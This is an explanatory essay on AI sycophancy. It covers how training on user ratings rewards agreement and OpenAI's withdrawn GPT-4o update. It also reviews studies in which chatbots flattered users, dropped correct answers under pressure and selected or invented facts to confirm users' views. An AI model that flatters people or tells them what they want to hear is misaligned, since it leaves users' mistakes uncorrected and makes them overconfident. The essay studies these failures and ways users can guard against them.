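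Suppose a user asks an AI why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and gets two answers to choose between. One explains why, and the other says that it isn't visible. If she is sure that the wall is visible, she will think the first answer is more accurate because it agrees with her, and choose it. Another user might suspect that the second answer is right but choose the first because it is more pleasant to read. Both users make the same choice, so the preference data can't distinguish their reasons.

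As with Prendergast's employee, the training goes wrong mainly when the chatbot has information about the user's opinion. Without it, the chatbot can score well only by being right or by repeating common mistakes, but if the user's question reveals what she thinks, the chatbot can also score well by agreeing with her.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues, gave early evidence that people's choices favour agreement. Naveed and Fain cite it as showing that preference data can favour answers that agree with the user even when they are no more truthful. The models in the paper also gave up correct answers when users challenged them, and gave more favourable feedback on work that users claimed to have written.

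### How training can enlarge a small preference

If the people who rate a chatbot's answers slightly prefer agreement, training can make the chatbot much more likely to agree. Suppose the chatbot endorses a user's wrong belief 20% of the time and corrects it the rest of the time, and raters comparing the two answers prefer the endorsement 55% of the time. Training can raise the rate of endorsement far above 55%, because the developer rewards the higher-scoring answer every time, however narrow its lead.

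A common type of reward model sets the gap between two answers' scores equal to the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. Developers also usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If p is the share of people who prefer the endorsement, the chatbot that does best under this combination has

new odds of endorsing = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^k

where k measures the strength of the training, and is larger when the penalty is smaller. The table shows how often the chatbot would endorse the wrong belief after training.

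| People who prefer the endorsement | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 17% | 8% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 23% | 41% | 65% |
| 60% | 27% | 65% | 94% |

With strong training, the result depends mostly on whether more than half of people prefer the chatbot to endorse a wrong belief. If 45% prefer the endorsement, training nearly eliminates it, and if 55% do, the chatbot endorses most wrong beliefs. Real training is more complicated, since the chatbot can give many different answers, developers combine several signals, and they may stop before reaching the best score. But the example shows how a small change in what a developer rewards could cause a large and sudden change in behaviour.

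### The GPT-4o update

Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in spring 2025. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

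The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback from users, memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each had seemed to be an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also thought the ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

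OpenAI also reported that the chatbot's memory of a user can make sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happens broadly. This would fit Prendergast's model, because a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has more information about what the user thinks.

OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed, and it was investigating its own mistake a few days after making it. Its account therefore supports the idea that training on users' ratings increases sycophancy, but it can't show that the ratings were the main cause. It also doesn't show that ratings are useless, since, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

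OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem for a related reason. In an A/B test, it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of people using the old one. It looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the chatbot. The users seemed to like the new model. But if users favour agreement, they will favour it in the test as well as in the training data, so the test can't catch the problem the training data caused. OpenAI's other automated tests also looked good, but none of those required before release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

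Users then helped to expose the mistake. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback, and by the Sunday after the release it was clear that something was wrong. So people don't reward every kind of agreement, and many probably dislike obvious flattery. Subtler agreement could escape this correction. The preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models tended to approve of whatever users had done. A version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the update, often did, yet it had caused no similar outcry.

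### Do people prefer an AI that takes their side?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often on average. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all 2,000 writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

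Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total to find out how users respond to this. In two of them, participants imagined having written one of four such posts. They read a reply that either approved of what the writer had done or agreed with the forum that she was in the wrong. The participants didn't know the forum's verdict. In the third experiment, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI that the researchers had instructed either to approve or to disapprove of the user's actions.

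The table shows how much higher people rated the approving AI, on scales that ran up to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, author's label varied (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Trust in its ability | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

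All these differences are statistically reliable but not huge. In the live conversations, trust in the AI's ability was about 8% higher and willingness to use it again was 13% higher. Approval also made people more certain that they had been in the right.

In the experiment that varied the label, some participants read that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. They rated the same reply higher when they believed a person had written it, but approval raised the ratings under either label.

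People didn't seem to recognise the approving AI as biased. In the live conversations, some called it "objective" or "fair", and the preprint reports that people used such words about it as often as about the disapproving AI. A user who knew the AI would have approved of almost anything should have given its approval almost no weight.

Still, these experiments compared approval with disapproval, and neither AI was meant to be balanced. According to the preprint, the approving AI in the live conversations was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the disapproving one to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Cheng and colleagues had asked people to recall ambiguous conflicts, so many participants probably had a decent case. They would have been right to trust an AI less if it condemned them no matter what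 they told it. The experiments with Reddit posts partly avoid this problem because the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, though its verdict is still only a widely shared opinion.

Cheng and colleagues say they had no neutral AI to compare the others with, because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured only whether people said, after a single session, that they would use the AI again.

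### An accurate AI that people liked less

Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Naveed and Fain included an ordinary chatbot in their comparison. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, one with no instructions and three with different instructions. The accuracy-first version was told to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. The mildly sycophantic version looked for reasons the user might be right and disagreed only very gently, while the strongly sycophantic version put agreement ahead of accuracy.

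Before testing the four versions on people, Naveed and Fain ran them through existing benchmarks. The second row of the table adds results for the two sycophantic versions on the earlier test, in which a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer.

| | Accuracy-first | No instructions | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on general knowledge, with no pressure | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
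| Right after repeated pressure | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Validates the user | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Accepts the user's framing without question | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Tells both sides of the same conflict that they aren't at fault | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |

The top two rows aren't comparable with each other because the general-knowledge test used a different and harder set of questions. But the top row shows that the instructions affected whether the model kept its answer when someone disagreed, and hardly affected what it could answer. The bottom row is direct evidence that approval didn't depend on the facts, since Naveed and Fain described each conflict to the model from opposite perspectives. Even without instructions, in a quarter of the conflicts it told both sides that they weren't at fault.

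In the first of two experiments, 200 people each discussed three topics with one of the four versions: whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day working week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They then rated the AI on five-point scales. The accuracy-first version scored lower than the version without instructions on both trust (3.73 compared with 4.26) and satisfaction (3.76 compared with 4.41). People also found it less respectful than each of the other three versions.

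This isn't evidence that people knowingly preferred a less accurate AI. The accuracy figures came from benchmarks. Participants used the accuracy-first version only on matters of opinion, so they never saw it keep a correct answer under pressure. They could see that it challenged them more, but not that it was more reliable on factual questions.

In the second experiment, 198 people wrote two complaint emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and then revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. People who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, while people who used the version without instructions added about 9. The final emails didn't reliably differ in quality, according to an AI grader that didn't know which version each person had used. So an AI that agrees more doesn't necessarily make its users' work worse, at least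 on a short email that most people can write well enough alone.

### Where the liking stops

A result from Naveed and Fain suggests a limit to how far users' ratings could push an AI towards sycophancy. People didn't rate either sycophantic version reliably higher than the version without instructions. Under pressure, the strongly sycophantic version gave up nearly all of its correct answers, far more than the version without instructions did, but people didn't trust it more or feel more satisfied with it.

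Each version had only about 50 users, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. If the result holds, ratings would pull an accuracy-first model back towards the ordinary model, which had no instructions, but would not make the ordinary model much more agreeable. Naveed and Fain suggest that the ordinary model may already be about as agreeable as users want. The withdrawn GPT-4o update fits this to some extent, since it seems to have been more agreeable than users would accept.

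There is also little direct evidence that agreement makes people use an AI more. Cheng and colleagues write that sycophancy "drives engagement", but they measured people's intentions, not their actual use. In Naveed and Fain's discussions, people exchanged about 3.6 messages per topic with the accuracy-first version and 3.3 with the strongly sycophantic one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they had at most seven exchanges per topic, and short paid tasks can't show which chatbot someone would return to for months.

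### Agreement or warmth

People may have liked the agreeable versions for their tone, since Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the tone of the answers as well as how often they agreed with the user. A version that disagrees very gently is pleasant to talk to, and the accuracy-first version may have seemed cold even though its instructions told it to be respectful. Naveed and Fain say they can't tell how much of the difference came from tone and how much from agreement.

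Cheng and colleagues separated the effects of approval and a friendly tone. In one experiment, they wrote each reply in two styles, one neutral and machine-like, the other casual and personal, like a message from a close friend. Approval raised people's ratings, but the friendly style had no reliable effect of its own on any of them. Tone mattered only for trust in the AI's integrity, where approval made less difference if the reply was friendly. So a friendly tone can't explain most of the preference for approving replies in that experiment.

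But an AI can be kind in what it says as well as in its tone. It can acknowledge that the user was hurt, or that her reasons made sense to her at the time, and still tell her that she was wrong. Neither study compared an answer like this with one that simply agrees. If users mainly want to feel understood, developers could satisfy them without giving up accuracy. But if users want to hear that they were right, or take agreement as a sign of competence, tact will not make up for disagreement.

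An AI can explain why it disagrees with a user, whereas the employee in Prendergast's model reports just a number, which the boss can only compare with her own. A user who reads a good reason might change her mind before she rates the answer, and her rating would then reward the AI for correcting her. So training on ratings doesn't have to produce sycophancy. Whether it does depends on how often people find corrections convincing, and they are least likely to when they are confident in a mistaken belief.

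### What developers have changed

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to its expert testers, and treat problems with a model's personality as a reason not to release it, even when users in an A/B test like the model. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it planned to change its training and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

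Testing directly for sycophancy is probably the most useful of these changes, because it doesn't depend on what users like. A tester who knows the right answer can check whether the model abandons it when someone objects. Measuring long-term satisfaction is a weaker safeguard. A user who loses money or a friend by following bad advice may stop being satisfied, but if she never learns that the advice was wrong, she will still be judging it on the same kind of evidence a year later.

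OpenAI also planned to let users choose among several default personalities. This could help people who want an AI to challenge them, but others could choose a personality that agrees with them more.

The promises don't show how much the models have improved. Naveed and Fain's tests of GPT-5.4-mini, a later OpenAI model, suggest that a good deal of sycophancy remains. As mentioned earlier, it agreed with users on contested questions 72% of the time. That was the lowest of three such results, and the highest was 80%. Each question had two possible answers, so an AI that ignored the user's view would match it about half the time. Naveed and Fain also asked the model for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical work. When the user said she really liked the work, the feedback was more positive in 95% of the comparisons where it differed. They didn't test the model side by side with the GPT-4o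 of 2025, so their results can't show which is better.

Instructions to put accuracy first reduce this sycophancy but don't remove it. With these instructions, the model still gave more positive feedback in 65% of comparisons when the user said she liked the work. A developer who made them the default would also be releasing a model that people in the experiment trusted less.

Cheng and colleagues doubt that competition will make AI systems less sycophantic, and want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before release. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a rival that reports the truth can expose a slanted source, so competition could sometimes help. That works only if users compare the two and can tell which is right. Someone who asks two chatbots the same question and gets different answers may just go with the one that agrees with her.

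## How agreement lets a first mistake survive

Someone who always goes with the chatbot that agrees with her loses little if she was already right. If she was wrong, the agreement leaves her mistake uncorrected, makes her more confident in it, and gives her a reason to stop looking for evidence against it. These effects can occur separately, and some are better supported than others.

### Counting 1,000 claims

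The reviewer is right on 70% of claims, so she misjudges 300 out of 1,000 at first. An independent AI that is right 95% of the time contradicts her on 285 of those 300, and also on 35 of the 700 she got right. If she switched to its answer in all 320 disagreements, she would be right on 950 claims. But if she counts every disagreement as the AI's mistake and keeps her own answer, she corrects none of those 285 errors and is still right on only 700.

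| AI | Her mistakes it confirms | Her mistakes it contradicts | Her correct answers it contradicts | Her accuracy if she always switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 95% accurate | 15 | 285 | 35 | 95% |
| Independent, 80% accurate | 60 | 240 | 140 | 80% |
| Copies her on half of claims | 180 | 120 | 70 | 75% |
| Copies her on all claims | 300 | 0 | 0 | 70% |

The AI that copies her on half of the claims judges the other half itself, with 80% accuracy. It copies 150 of her mistakes and makes the same mistake as her on 30 other claims.

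A reviewer who never changes her answer is right on 70% of claims whichever of these AIs she uses, but the AIs affect her confidence differently. The half-copying AI agrees with her on 810 claims, and she is wrong on 180 of those. If she believes she is right 90% of the time, and so estimates that this AI is right 89% of the time, she will be almost 99% sure of every answer they share and expect about 11 mistakes among the 810.

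The AIs also differ in how often they lead her to reread a file. Suppose that instead of taking the AI's word, she rereads the file whenever it contradicts her. Suppose also that rereading lets her fix half of the mistakes she rechecks and never spoils a correct answer. With the 95% AI she fixes about 142 mistakes and reaches 84% accuracy. With the half-copying AI she fixes 60 and reaches 76%, because it confirms more of her mistakes and she never rereads those files.

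### Mistakes that stay uncorrected

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested whether an agreeable chatbot leaves beginners' mistakes in place. They gave 24 undergraduates two programs that made predictions from data, one about incomes and one about wine quality, each with four planted errors. For each program, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong, rated how sure they were of 12 statements about it, worked on it with a chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes, and then rated the statements again.

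Each student used a different chatbot for each program. One had instructions to support whatever the student believed, and the other had no such instructions and usually corrected mistakes. Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's score with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was not reliably better than no improvement. The correcting chatbot moved students' wrong beliefs towards the truth, but the sycophantic one didn't. Neither had much effect on beliefs that were already correct.

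The students brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often and relied on them to a similar degree. But they spent 47% of their time with the sycophantic chatbot acting on unhelpful advice, compared with 3% with the other. Seventeen of the 24 didn't notice that one chatbot agreed with them more, and on average they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. Some who had noticed a difference blamed their own questions.

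The experiment probably overstates the harm sycophancy does in ordinary use. Before either chatbot answered, another model with access to the solutions identified the student's mistaken ideas for it. The correcting chatbot therefore had better information than an ordinary assistant would. The sycophantic chatbot also didn't reliably leave students with fewer correct beliefs, but it did affect how strongly they held their beliefs.

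Even the correcting chatbot failed to persuade one student, who was sure that the program wasn't overfitting (matching accidental details of the data it learned from). The chatbot explained that it was, but the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable for having given it. The student's reasoning was circular in the same way as the reviewer's, and the case shows that an accurate AI may fail to correct a mistake even when it gives its reasons.

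### Growing surer without getting closer

In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, people tried to guess the rule behind 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Every sequence the AI gave followed it, so the AI never said anything false. The groups differed only in how the AI chose the sequences. The last column shows the change in people's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, from the first round to the third.

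| How the AI chose the sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −57 points |
| With instructions to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −21 points |
| With instructions to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +10 points |
| With no instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5 points |

Suppose someone guesses that the numbers go up by 2. If the AI then shows her 8-10-12, she learns nothing, because that sequence fits both her guess and the true rule. If it shows her 2-8-14, she can discard her guess. The fixed list may have worked best because random sequences rule out several wrong guesses at once, including the guess that the numbers must increase.

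Most people who saw the fixed list still didn't find the rule, but they no longer believed they had found it. That is better than being wrong and confident, because they would have had a reason to keep looking. People whose AI fitted its sequences to their guess were also mostly wrong, and they had become more confident.

The results for confidence are stronger than those for discovery. Chance could easily explain the gap between 8.4% and 14.1%, but not the gap between 5.9% and 29.5%. About 16% of the people who saw the fixed list left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose AI fitted its sequences to their guess, so the groups may no longer have been fully comparable. A fifth AI was instructed to flatter people but not told how to choose sequences. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the rate with the ordinary chatbot. This suggests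 the choice of examples did more harm than the praise.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, reached a similar conclusion about politics. Across three experiments, 3,285 people had short conversations with a chatbot about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. People became more extreme and more certain when the chatbot validated their views, and less so when it challenged them.

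In the third experiment, some chatbots gave facts about the topic, and others only validated the person or disagreed with them (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). One-sided facts were the main reason people's attitudes became more extreme and certain, while validation explained how much they enjoyed the conversation. The paper had not been peer reviewed when Hedrih wrote about it in January 2026.

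These experiments show that a chatbot's choice of facts can make people more certain of their political attitudes. They can't show that false beliefs survived, because political attitudes aren't mistakes. Approval from a chatbot also made people surer of themselves in the personal conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied.

### Whether people stop looking

People tend to search in a one-sided way even without an AI. In the original version of the number task, which the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960, people proposed their own sequences and learned whether each one fitted the rule. The rule was that the numbers increase. People who thought it was "even numbers going up by 2" mostly proposed sequences like 8-10-12, so they kept hearing "yes". Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987 that this way of testing is often sensible, particularly when what a person is looking for is rare. It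 fails when the guess is narrower than the true rule, because everything that fits the guess also fits the rule.

An AI that picks examples to suit the user's guess does this one-sided testing for her. But participants in the experiment with GPT-5.1 couldn't choose their own sequences, so the results don't show whether the AI's confirmation made them less willing to search.

The nearest evidence comes from Bo and colleagues' study of students, who rated the correcting chatbot higher than the sycophantic one for helping them consider alternative ideas. One student who had relied heavily on the sycophantic chatbot explained, "I didn't ask for alternative ideas so it didn't give me any." Another asked it about a fault that the program didn't have, received code to fix it, and took this as a sign of being on the right track. The student then spent several exchanges trying to make the irrelevant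 code run instead of looking for a different explanation.

These are ratings and individual cases from one small study. A direct test would compare how many files a reviewer reopens, or how many other sources a user checks, after an AI agrees with her and after it disagrees. None of these experiments did this, so the idea that agreement makes people stop searching remains a plausible guess.

### How one confirmation affects the next answer

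Once an AI has confirmed a mistaken view, the user may judge later answers by that view. Suppose the reviewer is 70% sure of the outdated rule on second knee scans. An AI repeats her view each time the rule comes up, and she treats each repetition as an independent answer from an adviser who is right 80% of the time, so each one quadruples her odds that the rule is correct. Then a different AI, which really is independent and 80% accurate, applies the new rule. The table shows what happens if this contradiction comes after none, one, two or three confirmations.

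| Confirmations so far | How sure she is of the old rule | Score she gives the AI that contradicts it | How sure she is afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.30 | 37% |
| 1 | 90% | 0.10 | 70% |
| 2 | 97% | 0.03 | 90% |
| 3 | 99% | 0.01 | 97% |

If she hears the contradiction first, she should switch to the new rule. If she hears it after three confirmations, it hardly changes her view, although the confirmations gave her no information. The third column uses the agreement-in-confidence rule, which scores an AI that contradicts her by the chance that she is wrong. The more often she has heard the old rule, the lower the accurate AI scores. If she then gives its later answers less weight, or stops asking it, she will hear fewer contradictions and become even less likely to give up the old rule.

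Separate experiments support several of the steps. Chatbots often repeat users' views, confirmation makes people more confident, and people who get no feedback rate advisers partly by agreement. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred to talk to chatbots that validated them. People also saw these chatbots as unbiased, while they saw chatbots that challenged them as highly biased.

Other evidence casts doubt on this preference. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that participants didn't prefer more sycophantic advice. Jaquiery's participants only weakly preferred advisers who agreed with them.

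No experiment described here has followed the same people through the whole loop, from a first mistake to a settled belief that makes them reject a later correction, and so far the full loop has appeared only in models. The longest of these experiments on sycophantic AI, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, lasted three weeks but studied how people approach their closest relationships.

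### A perfect reasoner in the loop

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents such a model to explain why some people become convinced of bizarre ideas during long conversations with a chatbot. The Human Line Project, which collects these cases, has documented almost 300. The user in the model makes no errors of reasoning. In one example, she wants to know whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts out 50% sure. Each round of conversation has four steps.

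1. She states an opinion. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks one at random. A sycophantic one reports something that fits what she has just said, and invents it if necessary.
4. She updates her belief correctly, except that she assumes the chatbot is impartial. Each fact multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

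If she happens to voice a doubt about vaccines in the first round, a sycophantic chatbot gives her a reason to doubt them, and she becomes 60% sure that they are dangerous. She is then more likely to voice a doubt in the next round and get another reason. Once she has heard 12 more facts against vaccines than for them, she is over 99% sure that they are dangerous.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the false view. Fewer than 1% did with an impartial chatbot, compared with half when every answer was sycophantic. The rate was reliably higher than with the impartial chatbot even when only one answer in ten was sycophantic. A chatbot that invented facts at random also misled some users, but fewer, because its inventions didn't depend on what they had said.

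Banning invented facts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When the user voices a doubt, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two true facts supports it. When she says that vaccines are safe, the chance is 84%. So a chatbot that always picks the most agreeable true fact tends to strengthen whichever view she already leans toward. In the model with these numbers, about 15% of users would become 99% sure of the false view without hearing anything false.

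Warning the user also helps only partly. Chandra and colleagues gave her full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot behaves and let her estimate how often this one was sycophantic. She fell into the false belief much less often, but when 10% to 50% of the chatbot's answers were sycophantic, she still did so more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery was frequent enough for her to notice and discount. Warned users were more vulnerable to selectively presented facts than to made-up ones, probably because selection is harder to detect.

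These percentages don't estimate how many real people will come to believe something false. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot for 100 rounds, whereas a real one can ask a doctor. She also starts with no opinion, and Chandra and colleagues found lower rates when she started out leaning towards the truth. But a real user may reason less well than the simulated one. The model shows that careful reasoning is not enough protection when all of someone's evidence depends on what she has said.

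### When AI changes people's minds

Several experiments suggest that the loop is weaker in practice, or that an AI can break it. In the discussions run by Naveed and Fain, participants changed their rating of a topic in about 37% of conversations, and this hardly depended on how sycophantic the chatbot was (36% with the accuracy-first version and 39% with the strongly sycophantic one). Average confidence rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with no reliable difference between versions.

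The one sign of a difference was that people became less confident in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 4% with the ordinary chatbot. This result was borderline once Naveed and Fain adjusted for the number of tests they ran, and the strongly sycophantic version also had a higher rate than the ordinary one, at 10%. The study was small enough to have missed moderate effects. Its topics, such as a four-day working week, are less heated than abortion or gun control, and its accuracy-first version was not designed to challenge people's views by default. These differences may explain why Rathje and colleagues found more.

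Conlon and Schwardmann provide stronger evidence against the loop. They gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. The AI was sycophantic, offering more reasons for what a person was already inclined to do. Yet on average its advice moved people away from their initial leanings, which most of the experts they surveyed had not predicted. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect, so sycophancy did influence people, but the information in the advice usually outweighed it.

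The number-guessing experiment may have come out differently because its AI gave people only examples. A person learns nothing from an example that fits her wrong guess, but a slanted list of considerations can still include an objection she hadn't thought of. But people can move away from an initial leaning without becoming more accurate, and a single piece of advice can't show what happens after months of use. People who used AI more often outside the experiment moved further from their leanings. In the debugging study, sycophancy also seemed to do less harm to the students who used chatbots most.

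AI can also weaken false beliefs that people hold with some confidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, studied 2,193 Americans who had described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated it at least 50 out of 100 for how likely it was to be true. An AI then argued against the theory, using the person's own reasons. This reduced belief even when participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate. A single tailored message also reduced belief.

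The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had instructions to persuade people without evidence or arguments, though it still told them that the theory was false. So when people can see the reasons for a contradiction, they don't always treat it as the AI's mistake. The claims reviewer can't see the reasons, because the screen shows only "accept" or "reject".

But the researchers had told the AI which side to take. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that an AI can also raise people's belief in conspiracy theories by arguing for them. After the participants learned that the AI had misled them and another AI rebutted its false claims, their belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. A mistake that comes from an AI can therefore be easy to correct when someone knows about it and arranges the correction, as the researchers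 did here. A user who gets no outcome feedback has nobody to do this for her.

Correcting one false belief also does little to prevent the next. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), conversations with an AI that averaged seven minutes made people doubt conspiracy theories about recent events. In one experiment, though, the conversations didn't make them less inclined to see a conspiracy behind a later mass shooting. Their belief in other popular conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points, which may have been chance. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people likewise believed less misinformation after talking to an AI but didn't get better in the long run at telling true claims from false ones by themselves.

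## Ways to make agreement and disagreement informative

The researchers who corrected people's conspiracy beliefs already knew which claims were false. A user on her own doesn't know this, but she can restore some of the conditions that make agreement good evidence by keeping her judgment separate from the AI's, measuring how often she is right, and rechecking the cases where the two differ. Researchers have tested only some of these steps, and they have mostly measured whether people make better decisions rather than whether they judge the AI more accurately.

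### Answering first

The reviewer can write down her decision, and how sure she is of it, before she looks at the AI's verdict. She can then compare the verdict with her first judgment, which people can't reliably reconstruct afterwards.

It is less clear that answering first improves decisions. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who answered alone and then consulted the AI raised their average from 75% to 82%. Doctors who could use the AI from the start scored 85%, which isn't reliably different from 82%, but they did reliably better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first also took about a minute longer per case, though that difference could be due to chance.

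According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's reduces uncritical acceptance more reliably than showing them explanations. But three measures meant to make people think harder failed in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Writing an answer down may also make a person more attached to it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel found that people used others' estimates better when they hadn't yet formed an opinion. So although the reviewer's written answer makes the comparison with the AI more informative, it may also make her slower to act on the result.

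### Keeping the answer out of the prompt

An answer written before consulting the AI is only useful for comparison if the AI doesn't see it. In the doctors' trial, those who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI had instructions to analyse the case by itself before considering them. Everett and colleagues later examined 58 cases. When the AI had seen the doctor's three diagnoses, its own list included all of them in 48% of cases. When it hadn't, its list included all three of another doctor's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time.

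This analysis was small and unplanned, but the gap is large. It suggests that telling an AI to ignore the user's view is much less effective than withholding that view. It also means the trial didn't test the best version of answering first, in which the doctor writes down her diagnoses and the AI never sees them.

Sounding less expert probably won't make an AI's agreement more informative. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models become sycophantic mainly because the user states an opinion, and that her claimed expertise hardly matters. Attributing the opinion to someone else may help a little. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a finding that models yield more to views stated in the first person than in the third. It also cites work showing that the question "Are you sure?" can make a model abandon a correct answer, so a reversal after that question is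 poor evidence that the first answer was wrong.

Sometimes the wording of a user's question unavoidably gives away her view. She can then ask twice, in separate conversations, and suggest the opposite view the second time. Suppose a claims reviewer who is right 70% of the time thinks the insurer should pay for a knee scan. Her AI repeats whatever view the reviewer states on half of claims and judges the rest with 80% accuracy. She asks it once as someone inclined to pay and once as someone inclined to refuse.

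| The AI's two answers | What happened | How sure she should be that paying is right |
|---|---|---|
| Pay both times | It judged the claim itself and agrees with her | 90% |
| Refuse both times | It judged the claim itself and disagrees with her | 37% |
| Whichever view she suggested | It copied her at least once | 70%, as before |

The first two rows are as informative as the answers of an AI that never copies. The third row will apply to half of her claims, and from those she learns how often this AI copies but nothing about the claims themselves.

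Naveed and Fain saw real models behave as in the third row when they described conflicts from both sides, and *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) notes similar findings from earlier work. But none of the studies described here tested whether people who ask both ways end up trusting an AI more appropriately. Asking both ways also doesn't reveal shared mistakes. If the AI and the reviewer both learned the outdated rule on second scans, the AI will apply that rule whichever view she suggests.

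### Fifty checked claims

To interpret her agreement rate, the reviewer also needs to know her own accuracy. Suppose senior staff re-examine 50 of her past claims, chosen at random, without seeing her decision or the AI's. They find she was right on 35, or 70%. The standard error is about 6.5 points, so her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%.

She then finds that the AI agreed with her on 81% of her last 1,000 claims. An independent AI can't agree with her more often than she is right, so the 11-point gap suggests that the AI shares her mistakes. But the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors. If she were right 81% of the time, she would score this low on 50 claims about one time in 20. With 200 checked claims and the same percentages, the gap would be more than three standard errors, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

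She can learn more from the same 50 claims if the insurer kept the AI's verdicts on them. Suppose they came out like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 32 | 3 |
| Reviewer wrong | 6 | 9 |

The AI was wrong on 12 of the 50 claims, or 24%. If its mistakes were unrelated to hers, it should have been wrong on about 24% of the 15 claims she got wrong, which is three or four. It was wrong on nine. An overlap that large would happen by chance about three times in 10,000. So 50 claims can give strong evidence of shared mistakes, even though they give only a rough figure for her accuracy.

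The table doesn't show why the mistakes overlap. To find out, she could give the AI those nine claims again without showing it her decisions. If it now gets most of them right, it was probably copying her. If it makes the same mistakes, the more likely causes are a rule that both learned wrongly or files that would mislead anyone.

Fifty claims are also too few to show much about whether she or the AI is more accurate. The AI was right on 38 and she was right on 35. They disagreed on nine, and the AI was right on six of those, but a coin would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. The true rate at which the AI is right when they disagree could be anywhere from about 35% to 88%.

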